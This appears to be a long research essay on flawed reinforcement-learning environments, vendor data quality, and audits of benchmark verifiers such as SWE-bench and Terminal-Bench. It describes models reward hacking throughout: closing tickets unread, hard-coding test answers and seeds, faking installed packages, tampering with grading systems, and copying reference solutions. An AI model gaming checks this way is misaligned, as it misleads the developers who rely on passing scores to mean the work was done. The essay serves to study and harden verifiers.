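An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent sends a customer a proposal, then checks the record to confirm it. The cache still shows no proposal, so the agent reasonably sends it again, and the verifier fails the attempt because the customer received two. In another attempt, the agent leaves the deal alone and sends a friendly email, which earns 0.5 points. Sending the proposal would earn 1 point if the software worked. If the cache is out of date in 60% of attempts, it earns only 0.4 on average, less than the email,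 so training makes the model more likely to send emails. Wright sums up the lesson as "send nurture emails and avoid the pipeline" (the list of deals in progress).

If the cache were out of date in only 20% of attempts, the correct approach would still average 0.8 and the model would still learn it, though more slowly. The bug is harmful because it penalizes only one of the two approaches. A crash that affected both equally often would waste computing time without changing which approach scores better.

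In Wright's customer support example, a model can learn the wrong thing even when the software works perfectly. The environment gives a reward when a support ticket changes from "open" to "resolved". Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice. An agent that finds the duplicate payment, refunds it and closes the ticket gets the full reward, but so does an agent that closes the ticket without reading it. The honest approach is more likely to fail, and if it fails 30% of the time, it earns 0.7 on average, while closing the ticket unread always earns 1. The model therefore learns to close tickets without reading them. A verifier that checked the payment records for the refund would remove this shortcut.

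Only the support agent is reward hacking, because it exploits a false accept. The sales agent learned from false rejects to avoid part of its job. Both kinds of error make the models worse, but the support tickets are the bigger concern for a buyer who wants to reduce cheating.

Wright also lists faults that are harder to notice. An environment may fail to reset fully, so that one attempt gets the credit or blame for what an earlier one did. It may also return a default value when a request takes too long, so that the model never learns to try again. As a rule of thumb, Wright suggests that if the environment fails more than 5% of the time, the developer should fix it before blaming the model.

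That standard gets harder to meet as tasks get longer. Suppose a developer wants no more than 5% of attempts to run into a software failure, and failures are independent. If each attempt makes 20 requests to the environment, the software can fail at most about once in 390 requests. With 200 requests per attempt, the limit is about once in 3,900. So an environment can become several times more reliable and still spoil a larger share of attempts if each attempt makes ten times as many requests.

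Wright also complains of having to throw environments away after they ruin a training run. The developer loses time and money, but customers don't get a model that learned the wrong thing from those environments.

### Twenty to thirty vendors, and data of uncertain origin

In the AI Engineer talk, Cai says labs use 20 to 30 vendors because they don't trust any single vendor to maintain quality as it grows. If that is the reason, it strongly supports the critics, because buyers are taking on a lot of extra administration to protect themselves.

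But Cai's number is more reliable than the explanation that comes with it, because labs have other good reasons to use many vendors. A firm that knows medicine may not know tax law, competition lowers prices, and a lab may not want any single vendor to learn everything it is working on. Depending on one supplier is also risky. Landymore notes in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that Google and Scale AI stopped working together in 2025 after Meta bought 49% of Scale.

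Cai distinguishes two types of data. Type 1 data are records of real work, such as the changes programmers make to a shared project or a recording of someone using an application. Type 2 data are invented exercises, which Cai accuses "everybody" of passing off as Type 1. In Cai's view, exercises are fine for teaching a model the basics, but only real records can make it an expert.

An invented exercise contains only the difficulties its author thought of. A bookkeeper who makes up an invoice task might include two suppliers with similar names but miss a problem that a real ledger might contain, such as an invoice paid in the wrong currency and then half corrected. A model trained on the exercise could look competent and fail at its first real job. But whether a task is real or invented doesn't determine whether its verifier can be hacked. If Cai is right, buyers are getting less realism than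 they pay for, but their models won't necessarily do more reward hacking.

In the January 2026 essay *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, Cai puts some of the blame on buyers. Researchers who don't know a profession can't easily tell good data about it from bad, so vendors can pass off poor work as excellent. Cai also claims that many top labs now prefer to buy raw data and build environments themselves, because newer vendors' environments are still poor. Such a change would be better evidence than a complaint because it is expensive, but the motive is again uncertain. Barber and Denain give three other reasons for labs to do the work themselves: they avoid the vendor's profit margin, keep their plans confidential, and know some subjects better than any vendor.

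Cai talks to many people in the market but names no vendor that has mislabelled its data, and a claim about "everybody" is impossible to check. Cai also has a direct financial interest, because the business Cai announced at the end of the talk helps companies earn money from records of their real work, the same records Cai tells labs they need.

### Accounts from inside the vendors

In August 2026, a worker posting on X as @SkyeSharkie described a vendor where they had just lost their job. The worker didn't name the firm, which made training data for models that operate computers and software tools and used automatic checks as verifiers. According to the worker, nearly all its environments were hurried, vibe-coded imitations. Staff could mark an environment as broken, but the firm strongly discouraged this because it reduced how much data they produced. Instead, it wanted them to find the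 parts that worked and write tasks around those.

If only half of an expense system works, a task set in that half is sound as long as the model stays there. But the model is likely to reach the broken half at some point, because it may make a hundred attempts during training, while whoever writes the task takes only one route through the software.

The worker's other, more serious complaint is that the firm encouraged its staff, and the models that generated example attempts, to work around faults until the automatic check gave a pass. A model trained to imitate those examples learns that passing the check is what counts. The worker calls this encouragement to reward hack, a fair description if the workarounds left the actual job undone.

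This is one uncorroborated post, and the worker may be bitter about being laid off. But the post doesn't name the firm, so it can't do the firm much harm. The worker also believes the rush for volume is standard across the industry, but the only evidence is one earlier job, in synthetic 3D data, where managers applied the same pressure.

Reporting from 2025 about Scale AI is better documented, though it concerns older kinds of data. Landymore summarizes an investigation by the magazine *Inc*, which obtained internal documents about a programme Scale ran between March 2023 and April 2024 to help train Google's AI. The programme was meant for experts, but many contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT, and former contractors said many of them got paid for it. One former manager said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients asked for,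 and that Scale once added 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some of the spammers Scale caught disguised their internet connections to get back in.

Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before delivering data to customers. Both sides could be largely right, because the documents cover what contributors submitted, and only spam that got past the safeguards could have harmed Google's models. The former contractors had reason to resent Scale, which many workers have accused of wage theft, and Scale had reason to protect its reputation.

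In the year that it invested about $14 billion in Scale, Meta also had a project at Mercor that employed some 5,000 labelers at its peak, as Futurism reported. On its own, this is weak evidence that Meta's researchers doubted Scale's data, because a company that needs that much labeling would probably use several vendors anyway, and Mercor abruptly closed the project before the end of the year.

The Scale documents are also the most direct evidence that contractors have used AI to do their work. Supervisors there were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, which tries to detect text written by ChatGPT. Vendors still worry about this. According to Outsource Accelerator, time-tracking software monitors contractors who review AI-written articles, to stop them from using AI for the reviews. The monitoring suggests that companies expect some cheating, but it doesn't show how much occurs or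 whether the software prevents it. Such cheating is a danger for RL because, as Foody points out, models can't reliably write criteria for their own mistakes. If a contractor has a chatbot write a rubric, a model trained on that rubric could make those mistakes without losing marks.

Contractors who do all their own work may still have reason to write bad questions. Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data*, an essay by someone whose job includes training models on this material, describes contractors who must write questions that are difficult for a model. If the model quickly gets a question right, they earn nothing for their time. But the model can also be marked wrong because a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong, so without careful review, this rule pays contractors for mistakes.

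### Chinese buyers' defences

Reports from China give more detail on how buyers respond to bad data. When large Chinese developers blacklist a vendor, the ban is permanent, according to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (November 2026). Huxiu's *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (2026) adds that orders go through repeated acceptance checks and customers can reduce or cancel an order that falls short.

These defences exist because some deliveries have been terrible. The Huxiu article from November retells another outlet's story about an order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. A leading developer in Beijing paid 50 yuan (about $7) per item. The main contractor kept nearly 40% and passed the work to a second firm at 30 yuan, which subcontracted it again at 12 to 15 yuan. The students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, or 3 to 6% of what the developer paid. Because buyers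 usually inspected only 3 to 5% of a delivery, the subcontractors did the first 5% carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest.

Buyers can easily defeat this trick by sampling at random, because it works only if they inspect items from the front of the delivery. If an inspector picked just two items at random, the chance that both came from the careful 5% would be one in 400. The inspector would still have to recognize a bad answer, which isn't always easy in law or medicine. But the fraud should disappear quickly once buyers sample properly, so it is better evidence of how careless some buyers were than of what they receive now.

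Even careful buyers have trouble agreeing on which data is good. Huxiu reports that developers often judge data by eye or by a trial on a very small model, and that one company may praise a batch that another finds useless. Both could be correct, because a batch too easy for one model may suit a weaker one. A vendor's list of satisfied customers is therefore little help to the next buyer, and buyers can blacklist a vendor for reasons unrelated to its verifiers.

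Some buyers may not be trying very hard to get good data. A person who buys data for leading developers told Huxiu that once a company has approved the budget, buying more surely can't make the results worse. More data can make them worse if the share of sound items in it is below the break-even level. The article also mentions vendors who secretly promise shares or a cut of the profits to people who influence purchases. That would help explain how bad data could be sold to expert customers, but the claim is second-hand and given without names.

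Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on training models after pretraining, says in the article that nearly all small startups sell synthetic data that a person has checked only briefly, if at all. Su makes an exception for a few leading firms that do hire experts. Synthetic tasks aren't necessarily bad, and Xiaomi and Reflection both generate their own. They become a problem when a vendor charges for expert work but skips the checking.

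### Evidence of improvement

Cai says that every data company claims to have the "best data", and they can't all be right. A Scale AI researcher gives a more useful account in TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an interview from October 2026. The researcher says that full-time staff are more capable but harder to scale up, while a crowd of freelancers is flexible but each person's quality is hard to guarantee. According to the researcher, Scale's advantage is its experience in checking both the data and the people. One would expect a Scale employee to say this, but the researcher's admission that crowd work is hard to control makes the claim more believable. The company has also had good reason to learn from its problems in 2023.

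Vendors hire better-qualified people than they used to and pay them more. The top rate is $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Huxiu reports that Handshake employs about 800 experts full-time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. At Sacra's estimate of hourly earnings, that would be roughly an hour and a half of work a day.

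High pay should reduce some of the problems at Scale, since a well-paid lawyer has more to lose by submitting gibberish. It is weaker evidence that the verifiers are hard to cheat. A lawyer who does this work for an hour and a half a day may know the law well but have little practice at spotting how a model could cheat. Better experts probably make tasks more realistic and answer keys more accurate, while the loopholes depend more on the vendor's engineers and reviewers.

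Environments have also become more reliable, according to Huxiu's report on the Chinese market. It says that in 2025 some teams' models often failed evaluation tasks because the underlying system broke down, and that running many tasks at once could crash an environment. Such failures were reportedly much rarer in 2026. The report gives no figures or named source for this improvement, but its account contradicts the simplest version of the complaint, that everything gets worse as volume grows. Wright's sales agent also went wrong when its environment broke down under heavy load.

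Barber and Denain say that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but not whether they heard this from the interviewees. If it is true, better tasks are one possible explanation. Developers could also have thrown out more of the bad tasks they bought, or trained their models specifically not to cheat. Either would reduce hacking even if vendors' tasks had not improved.

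### Occurrence, frequency and trend

The testimony leaves little doubt that serious failures happen. Researchers who buy tasks, founders who sell them and a worker who helped make them describe similar faults: broken copies of software, verifiers that a model can fool, and too little time for checking. Because these people have different interests, sales talk or resentment is unlikely to explain their agreement.

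It is much harder to infer how common the failures are. Suppose there are 100 vendors with 200 employees each. If five of the vendors are badly run, 1,000 people could write a post like the one on X, and if fifty are, 10,000 people could. We would expect at least one post in either case, so seeing one barely helps distinguish a market with a few bad firms from one where half are bad. People are also more likely to write about a disaster than about a successful delivery, and confidentiality agreements may keep some from writing at all.

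The few sources that compare one year with another disagree on whether quality is improving. Huxiu's report describes fewer crashes, and Barber and Denain describe less hacking. Cai wrote in January that poor environments from newer vendors were an enduring problem, and the worker on X saw the same rush for volume in 2026 as in 2023. All four could be right. Buyers easily notice crashes and can complain or refuse to pay, but a loophole in a verifier may go unnoticed until a model finds it. Crashes could therefore become rare while hackable tasks remain just as common.

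## Audits of tasks, verifiers and training sets

Auditors can find loopholes before a training run exposes them. They usually have a model try to get full marks by cheating, as Reflection did to screen its tasks. Unlike testimony, this lets them calculate the share of attempted tasks that the model beat.

### How an audit works

To audit the hurried script for invoice 5518, the auditor has an attacker model make an entry and runs the script on it. If the entry passes, the auditor compares the resulting ledger with the one that the reference solution produces. A pass alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because the attacker may have done the job correctly.

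Most published audits cover programming, where the comparison is easy to automate. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported bug in an open-source Python project. The verifier runs the project's tests, and the reference solution is the fix that the project adopted. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to attack 49 of these tasks. The model received the bug report, the tests, the first 30 lines of the reference solution and an instruction not to submit that fix. It could propose up to three wrong fixes per task.

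Of the 127 fixes Rajan ran, 25 passed, across 14 tasks. Rajan then removed any passing fix that was equivalent to the reference solution, first by comparing the text and then by running both versions. To run them, another model wrote a short program that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs and recorded the results. On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing fix behaved differently from the reference.

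Some of these fixes are obviously wrong. One task was to correct how Django, a framework for building websites, handles a type of binary data called a memoryview. The test uses the word "memoryview" as its sample data, and one accepted fix returned that word whatever the data was.

The first version of Rajan's study lacked the comparison and reported 28.6%. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker's only "exploits" that passed were the correct fix.

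### A stronger attacker finds more

Rajan then repeated the attack with the same tasks and tests but a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The share of hackable tasks rose to an average of 57.8% over three runs. The model hacked 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) in at least one run.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the fix is off on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
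| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is stricter, because two fixes can differ on some obscure input and both be acceptable. The bottom row is closer to training, where the model doesn't see the reference solution. But a model in training may get a hundred attempts at a task and a score for each, while Rajan's attacker proposed a few fixes and got no feedback. The rate in training could therefore be higher than 32%.

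An older check of the same benchmark, which *Veritas* cites, found that tests accepted wrong fixes in only 26 of the 500 tasks (about 5%). Estimates of the hackable share of SWE-bench Verified are therefore 5%, 22%, 32% or 58%, depending on who checked and how, so a rate means very little unless the attacker is named. Rajan's 49 tasks also come from just two of the benchmark's 12 projects, because Rajan took them from the top of the list.

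This also happens outside programming. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes a verifier that works without a reference answer. It rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. This supports the complaint that quality falls behind what stronger models need.

Public leaderboards show modest signs of the effect. Rajan collected the results of 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that they passed the tasks Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. This gap isn't good evidence of widespread cheating, because a model can hack a task only if it can pass it at all, and tasks that one model can pass are usually easier for every model. Most of the gap disappeared when Rajan compared hackable tasks only with others that Sonnet 5.5 could pass. The remaining gap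 was statistically detectable once Rajan pooled all three attacks.

### Command-line and office tasks

The largest audit here is in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The team had three models try to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five collections, all carried out through typed commands. The models couldn't see the verifiers' code. They passed 4,848 times, and another model acting as judge classified about 75% of those passes as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The judge found hacks on 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. The team checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

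That 22% matches Rajan's lower figure only by coincidence, since the attackers and tasks were different. The rate varied widely between collections. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which many developers use to report results, 47 of 89 tasks were hackable.

Many of the tasks had several loopholes. In one, the model must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attackers passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process with the right label, or replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. Blocking one of these loopholes would have left the other two open.

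Public audits of simulated office software are scarcer. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined two public examples by manually adding errors to correct attempts. In one AppWorld task, a model must request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for a work dinner. Abrich sent one of the requests twice, and the tests still passed because they match each request to a coworker but don't count the requests.

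Abrich audited 16 kinds of AppWorld task. In five of them, repeating the last action changed the stored data, and the tests missed the duplicate in two of those five. WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow, did worse. When its verifier ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 attempts in which Abrich had filled in an unrequested form field. Both verifiers caught every harmful omission and wrong value that Abrich planted. They checked that the requested change had happened but didn't reliably check that nothing else had changed. A hurried author of the invoice script would be most likely to leave out that second check.

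Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so these counts don't measure how common such gaps are. But the mistake is realistic, since 29 failed attempts in AppWorld's own test runs sent the same payment request twice. Three published RL methods train on tasks that include the work dinner task, and all three would give full reward to an attempt that sends a duplicate request. Abrich points out that this reward wouldn't push a model towards duplicates, because a correct attempt earns just as much, but it would fail to correct a model that already sends them.

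### Wrong answers in real training data

A hackable task harms a model only if the model submits something wrong and gets rewarded for it, so Rajan also checked attempts that had already been used as training data.

SWE-smith is a public collection of programming tasks. Its makers released 5,016 recorded attempts, all of which had passed the tests, that they had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model learned by imitating these attempts rather than by RL, but the tests still determined what it learned from, as they would in RL. Rajan set aside the fixes that matched the reference solution, then ran 873 of the others and compared their behavior with that of the reference solution.

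Of the 873 rewarded fixes, 530 behaved differently from the reference solution on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the bug report describes. Not all of these 169 were wrong, since many differed only in something like ordering or formatting. A model reviewed each of them and judged 60 to be wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the rewarded fix followed the bug report more closely than the reference solution did.

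One of the wrong fixes could directly teach a model to cheat. Tests that involve randomness often start the random number generator from a fixed seed so that they give the same result every time. This fix checked for the seeds that the tests used and returned the expected answers from a table. Another wrong fix removed two security checks from a login service, which is bad engineering rather than cheating. A model that imitates it learns to be careless, but not necessarily to write code that detects tests.

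Rajan ran the same kind of audit on two more public sets:

| Training set | Attempts with a clear result | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

The lower rate for Open-SWE-Traces may not reflect improvement over time, even though NVIDIA released it in October 2026, well after the other two sets. Rajan used a stricter review for that set and describes 2.3% as a lower bound. If every doubtful case were wrong, the rate would be 4.4%. Seven of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces were incomplete or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work, so a model could ignore the bug and still get full marks.

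All the labels came from Claude models rather than people, and the models disagreed somewhat. In SWE-smith, a second reviewer confirmed 56 of the 60 fixes that the first had labelled wrong and added 32 more, so the rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. Rajan did not choose the 12 SWE-smith projects at random. Rajan also excluded fixes identical to the reference, so the share of wrong fixes among all rewarded attempts is slightly lower than in the table.

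Even a set with 10% defective items is far from the "useless" data that some insiders describe. By the earlier formula, a set that is 93% sound does net harm only if a defective item does more than 13 times as much harm as a sound one does good. This could happen if the model generalizes from the cheating, but we can't determine from the audits whether it does.

Models also seem to submit wrong work less often than the attack rates suggest. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan checked 1,344 passing fixes from five leading models and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The true rate could be well above 0.9%, because Rajan counted a fix as wrong only if it gave a different result on a stated requirement and three model reviews rejected it. TestJack, another audit that Rajan mentions, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, though it covered different models and attempts.

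### Tests that reject correct work

Attackers look for wrong answers that pass, so they can't find false rejects, which are correct answers that the verifier fails. Auditors look for false rejects by starting with tasks that good models fail and checking whether the model or the task is at fault.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024 by having engineers screen an older set of tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the instructions didn't request. For example, one task is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code.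 Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that gives the function another name fails.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests are one of the main reasons a strong model fails, so this selection favored faulty tasks. About 82 of the reviewed tasks were faulty. That puts the share for the full benchmark of 500 at 16% or more, since OpenAI didn't review the other 362.

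In the same article, OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, from the data vendor Scale AI. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later. Its July 2026 article, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken, and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, confirmed 249.

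The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so accept wrong solutions. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. By either count, these false accepts were the less common kind of fault. But the filter may have missed some, because it drew partly on models' failures, and models don't often fail a task with a loophole.

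Models also pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro by the time of the audit, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks they passed make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Models may pass some of these by exploiting weak tests and others from memory. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks in the older benchmark, and in one of them the model's reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes.

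False rejects are a particular problem for buyers who want difficult tasks. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest. A developer who looks for tasks that a model solves once or twice in sixteen attempts will also select easy tasks with bad verifiers. If a model entered an invoice correctly every time, but the script rejected nine out of ten correct entries over the spelling of the supplier's name, the task would seem to have the right difficulty.

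### Questions written by experts

Vendors now sell mainly on expert knowledge, so audits of expert-written material are especially relevant. The best-studied example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. A team from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety organized it, with many outside contributors (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. About 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organizers hadn't required them to check the answer fully. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a lower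 rate for physics, with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions.

The only audit of the full set is Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which outside experts examined every question, with models as a cross-check. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The share of sound questions is higher than the 27% accepted unchanged, because some corrections affected only the written explanation, which isn't used in scoring, and "uncertain" often means that the team lacked the expertise to decide.

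The test scores allow a better estimate. After the corrections, models gained about 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, and about 8 to 11 points on the whole set. Unchanged questions can't have contributed much to the gain, so the ratio of the second number to the first is roughly the share of questions that changed. For the seven models with published scores, that ratio is between 24% and 29%. Around a quarter of the questions therefore probably had a fault that affected scoring, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. However, models helped to propose the corrections, which may have biased some of the new answers towards those that models tend to give.

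Hard questions seem to have more errors than ordinary ones. *Minding the Data Quality Gap* cites an error rate of 6.5% for MMLU, an older and much easier set, although up to 57% of MMLU's virology questions were faulty. Harder questions may have more errors because fewer people can check them. The pattern also fits the earlier calculation, in which selecting questions that a model is marked wrong on raises the share with mistakes in the answer key.

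### What repair costs

Vendors can fix many of these faults, sometimes cheaply. After the complaints about SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI and Reflection reviewed all 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they repaired 391 and removed 89. For the difficult cases, they hired 23 software engineers, who worked 404 hours in total. At $100 an hour, that would be about $40,000, or $63 for each of the 642 tasks in the new version. Even if the teams' own time and the cost of running models doubled the cost per task, it would still be less than the usual price of a cheap new task.

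The team repaired or discarded 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark, but this isn't the defect rate because some repairs didn't fix a real defect. In 223 cases, the team changed only the grading files, often so that the verifier would run the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Another 15 repairs reworded instructions that had no real defect.

Many other repairs added a missing fact to the instructions. One task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. Its test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to report "Sample.app", so Dan and colleagues added a phrase about removing the ".app" ending. They checked such repairs by giving the new instructions to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They accepted a repair only if that engineer's work passed the tests.

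The engineers discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with weak tests and repaired one, because they didn't write new tests. Fixing a false accept requires a test that blocks the wrong answers and still accepts every right one, whereas most false rejects can be fixed with a sentence.

This may explain why Rajan, attacking 100 of the 642 tasks in the cleaned benchmark, found 23 still hackable. One task was to rewrite search queries, and the hack that passed was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Four hundred hours of expert work had made the benchmark much fairer to correct solutions but had not closed many of its loopholes.

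Some loopholes lie in the grading system and affect every task. *Veritas* describes an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because each verifier ran on a system that the agent could alter. The remedy is to copy the agent's work to a clean system and grade it there, which Dan and colleagues did for the new version. They also cut off internet access, after a leading model had copied reference solutions from the web on 351 tasks.

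Zeng and colleagues automated the rest of the process. After moving the verifier to a separate system, they had one model attack it and another fix each flaw it found, for up to 15 rounds. The attacker could read the verifier's code, which helped a fairly weak model find flaws that a stronger one might exploit later. They accepted a fix only if known good solutions still passed and a fresh model could still solve the task without cheating the verifier.

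They tested the result on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with a stronger attacker, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its attempts to cheat succeeded 69.9% of the time before the repairs and 12.1% afterwards. Its honest success rate fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%. Without the safeguards on repairs, it fell to 71.2%.

The hardened verifiers are still far from secure. When Opus 5 could read their code, it cheated successfully in 63.1% of attempts, down from 99.3%. A model in training normally can't read the code, but it can learn a lot about the verifier from its scores, so its success rate might be between 12% and 63%. The method also worked less well on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, where Opus 5's success rate without the code fell from 90.1% to 35.1%.

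Repairs by models need checking too. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the hacks in SWE-bench Verified, and the reference solution failed 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result. One test required a function that encodes special characters to decode them instead. A vendor who added that test would have made the task impossible. Asking a second model whether the repairs worked didn't help much. In one experiment, it classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

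The solution is to keep a new test only if the reference solution passes it and the hack fails it. With this rule and newer models, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in SWE-smith's data. The original check of 873 attempts cost $45.88 in model fees, about five cents each, so at least for programming, cost is a poor reason to release tasks that nobody has tried to hack.

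### Public sets and private deliveries

Nearly all these audits cover public material, while vendors' main business is private. *Minding the Data Quality Gap* describes the private checks as a mixture of spot checks, contributors' credentials and agreement between reviewers. All of these have weaknesses. For example, reviewers may disagree because the work is bad, the instructions are ambiguous or experts hold different views.

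Private tasks could be better than public ones, because a developer pays for them and can refuse a bad batch, whereas researchers often build public sets automatically from old code. They could also be worse, because outsiders can't examine them and expose the vendor's mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro are perhaps the best guide, since Scale AI helped create both and had its reputation at stake. Between a quarter and a third of each set seems to have been faulty on release. Vendors probably don't routinely take much more care over tasks that only one customer sees, although that customer may well find and remove many of the faults before training.

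The audits are even weaker evidence on whether quality is rising. Newer sets do look better in Rajan's audit, where attacks with Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on only 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks and 2 of 62 Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks, compared with more than half of the SWE-bench Verified sample. But some of the difference comes from the method, because Rajan allowed fewer attempts per task on the newer sets and applied a stricter definition of a hack. Improvement is plausible for Terminal-Bench in particular, because its maintainers adopted an early version of Zeng and colleagues' attack-and-repair method. Zeng and colleagues' figure of 47 out of 89 for Terminal-Bench 2.0 isn't directly comparable with Rajan's, however, because they used three other attackers and a different judge. To measure a trend, an auditor would have to use the same attacker, with the same number of attempts, on successive deliveries.

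## Why reinforcement learning magnifies some errors and not others

Audits count defective tasks, but how much harm a defective task does depends on what the model learns from it. Two verifiers can have the same error rate, yet one only slows training while the other trains the model to cheat. The difference depends on whether the model can cause the errors through its own behaviour.

### Errors unrelated to the model's behaviour

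Suppose the script for invoice 5518 is careful but runs on a faulty server that sometimes returns the wrong verdict. Let s be the share of attempts that are truly correct. The verifier accepts a wrong entry with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. Correct attempts then add s(1 − b) to the average reward and wrong ones add (1 − s)a, which gives

**expected reward = a + (1 − a − b)s**

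With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a model that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.31, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.52. The noise shrinks the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.21, but the better model still gets more reward.

GRPO compares attempts at the same task with one another, so the constant a cancels out and the training signal depends on the factor 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J. While a + b is below 1, training still reinforces correct work. At 1, the verdicts contain no information. Above 1, the verifier rewards wrong work more often than correct work, so training makes the model worse.

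Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) apply this to GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. They predict that when J is positive, random errors change how fast a model improves but not its final performance, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. They tested this on Python problems by randomly flipping the verdicts of a reliable checker. The success rate rose from 12.8% to 20.8% with clean verdicts, barely moved when J was 0, and fell to 0.16% when J was −0.1.

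The two kinds of random error aren't equally harmful, however. With J fixed at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when the checker rejected 70% of correct answers, but only 14.6% when it accepted 70% of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues' equations suggest why. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in a group, so the learning signal is J divided by that spread. If the model rarely succeeds and the checker accepts no wrong answers, few answers are rewarded, so the spread is small and the signal is strong. If the checker accepts most wrong answers, the spread is larger and the signal is weaker. For a model that starts at 12.8%, the signal is about 1.56 with false rejects and 0.68 with false accepts, so learning should begin more than twice as fast with false rejects. Random false accepts are therefore a particular problem on hard tasks. False rejects should become the more harmful error late in training,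 when the model is nearly always right and most failures in a group are false rejects.

The result also has limits. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model that collapsed when random flips affected 30% of questions, although J was 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower learning. Even when errors only slow learning, a developer who stops after a fixed number of steps will end up with a weaker model.

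Most verifiers repeat the same errors rather than making them at random. A script that reads the same ledger twice normally gives the same verdict both times. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) contrasts the errors of a real test suite, which recur on the same tasks, with the random flips in earlier studies, which researchers redrew on each pass through the data.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

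Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on the task and the response. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. *Checking the Checkers* calls a systematic false accept exploitable if the model can produce the behaviour that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that behaviour.

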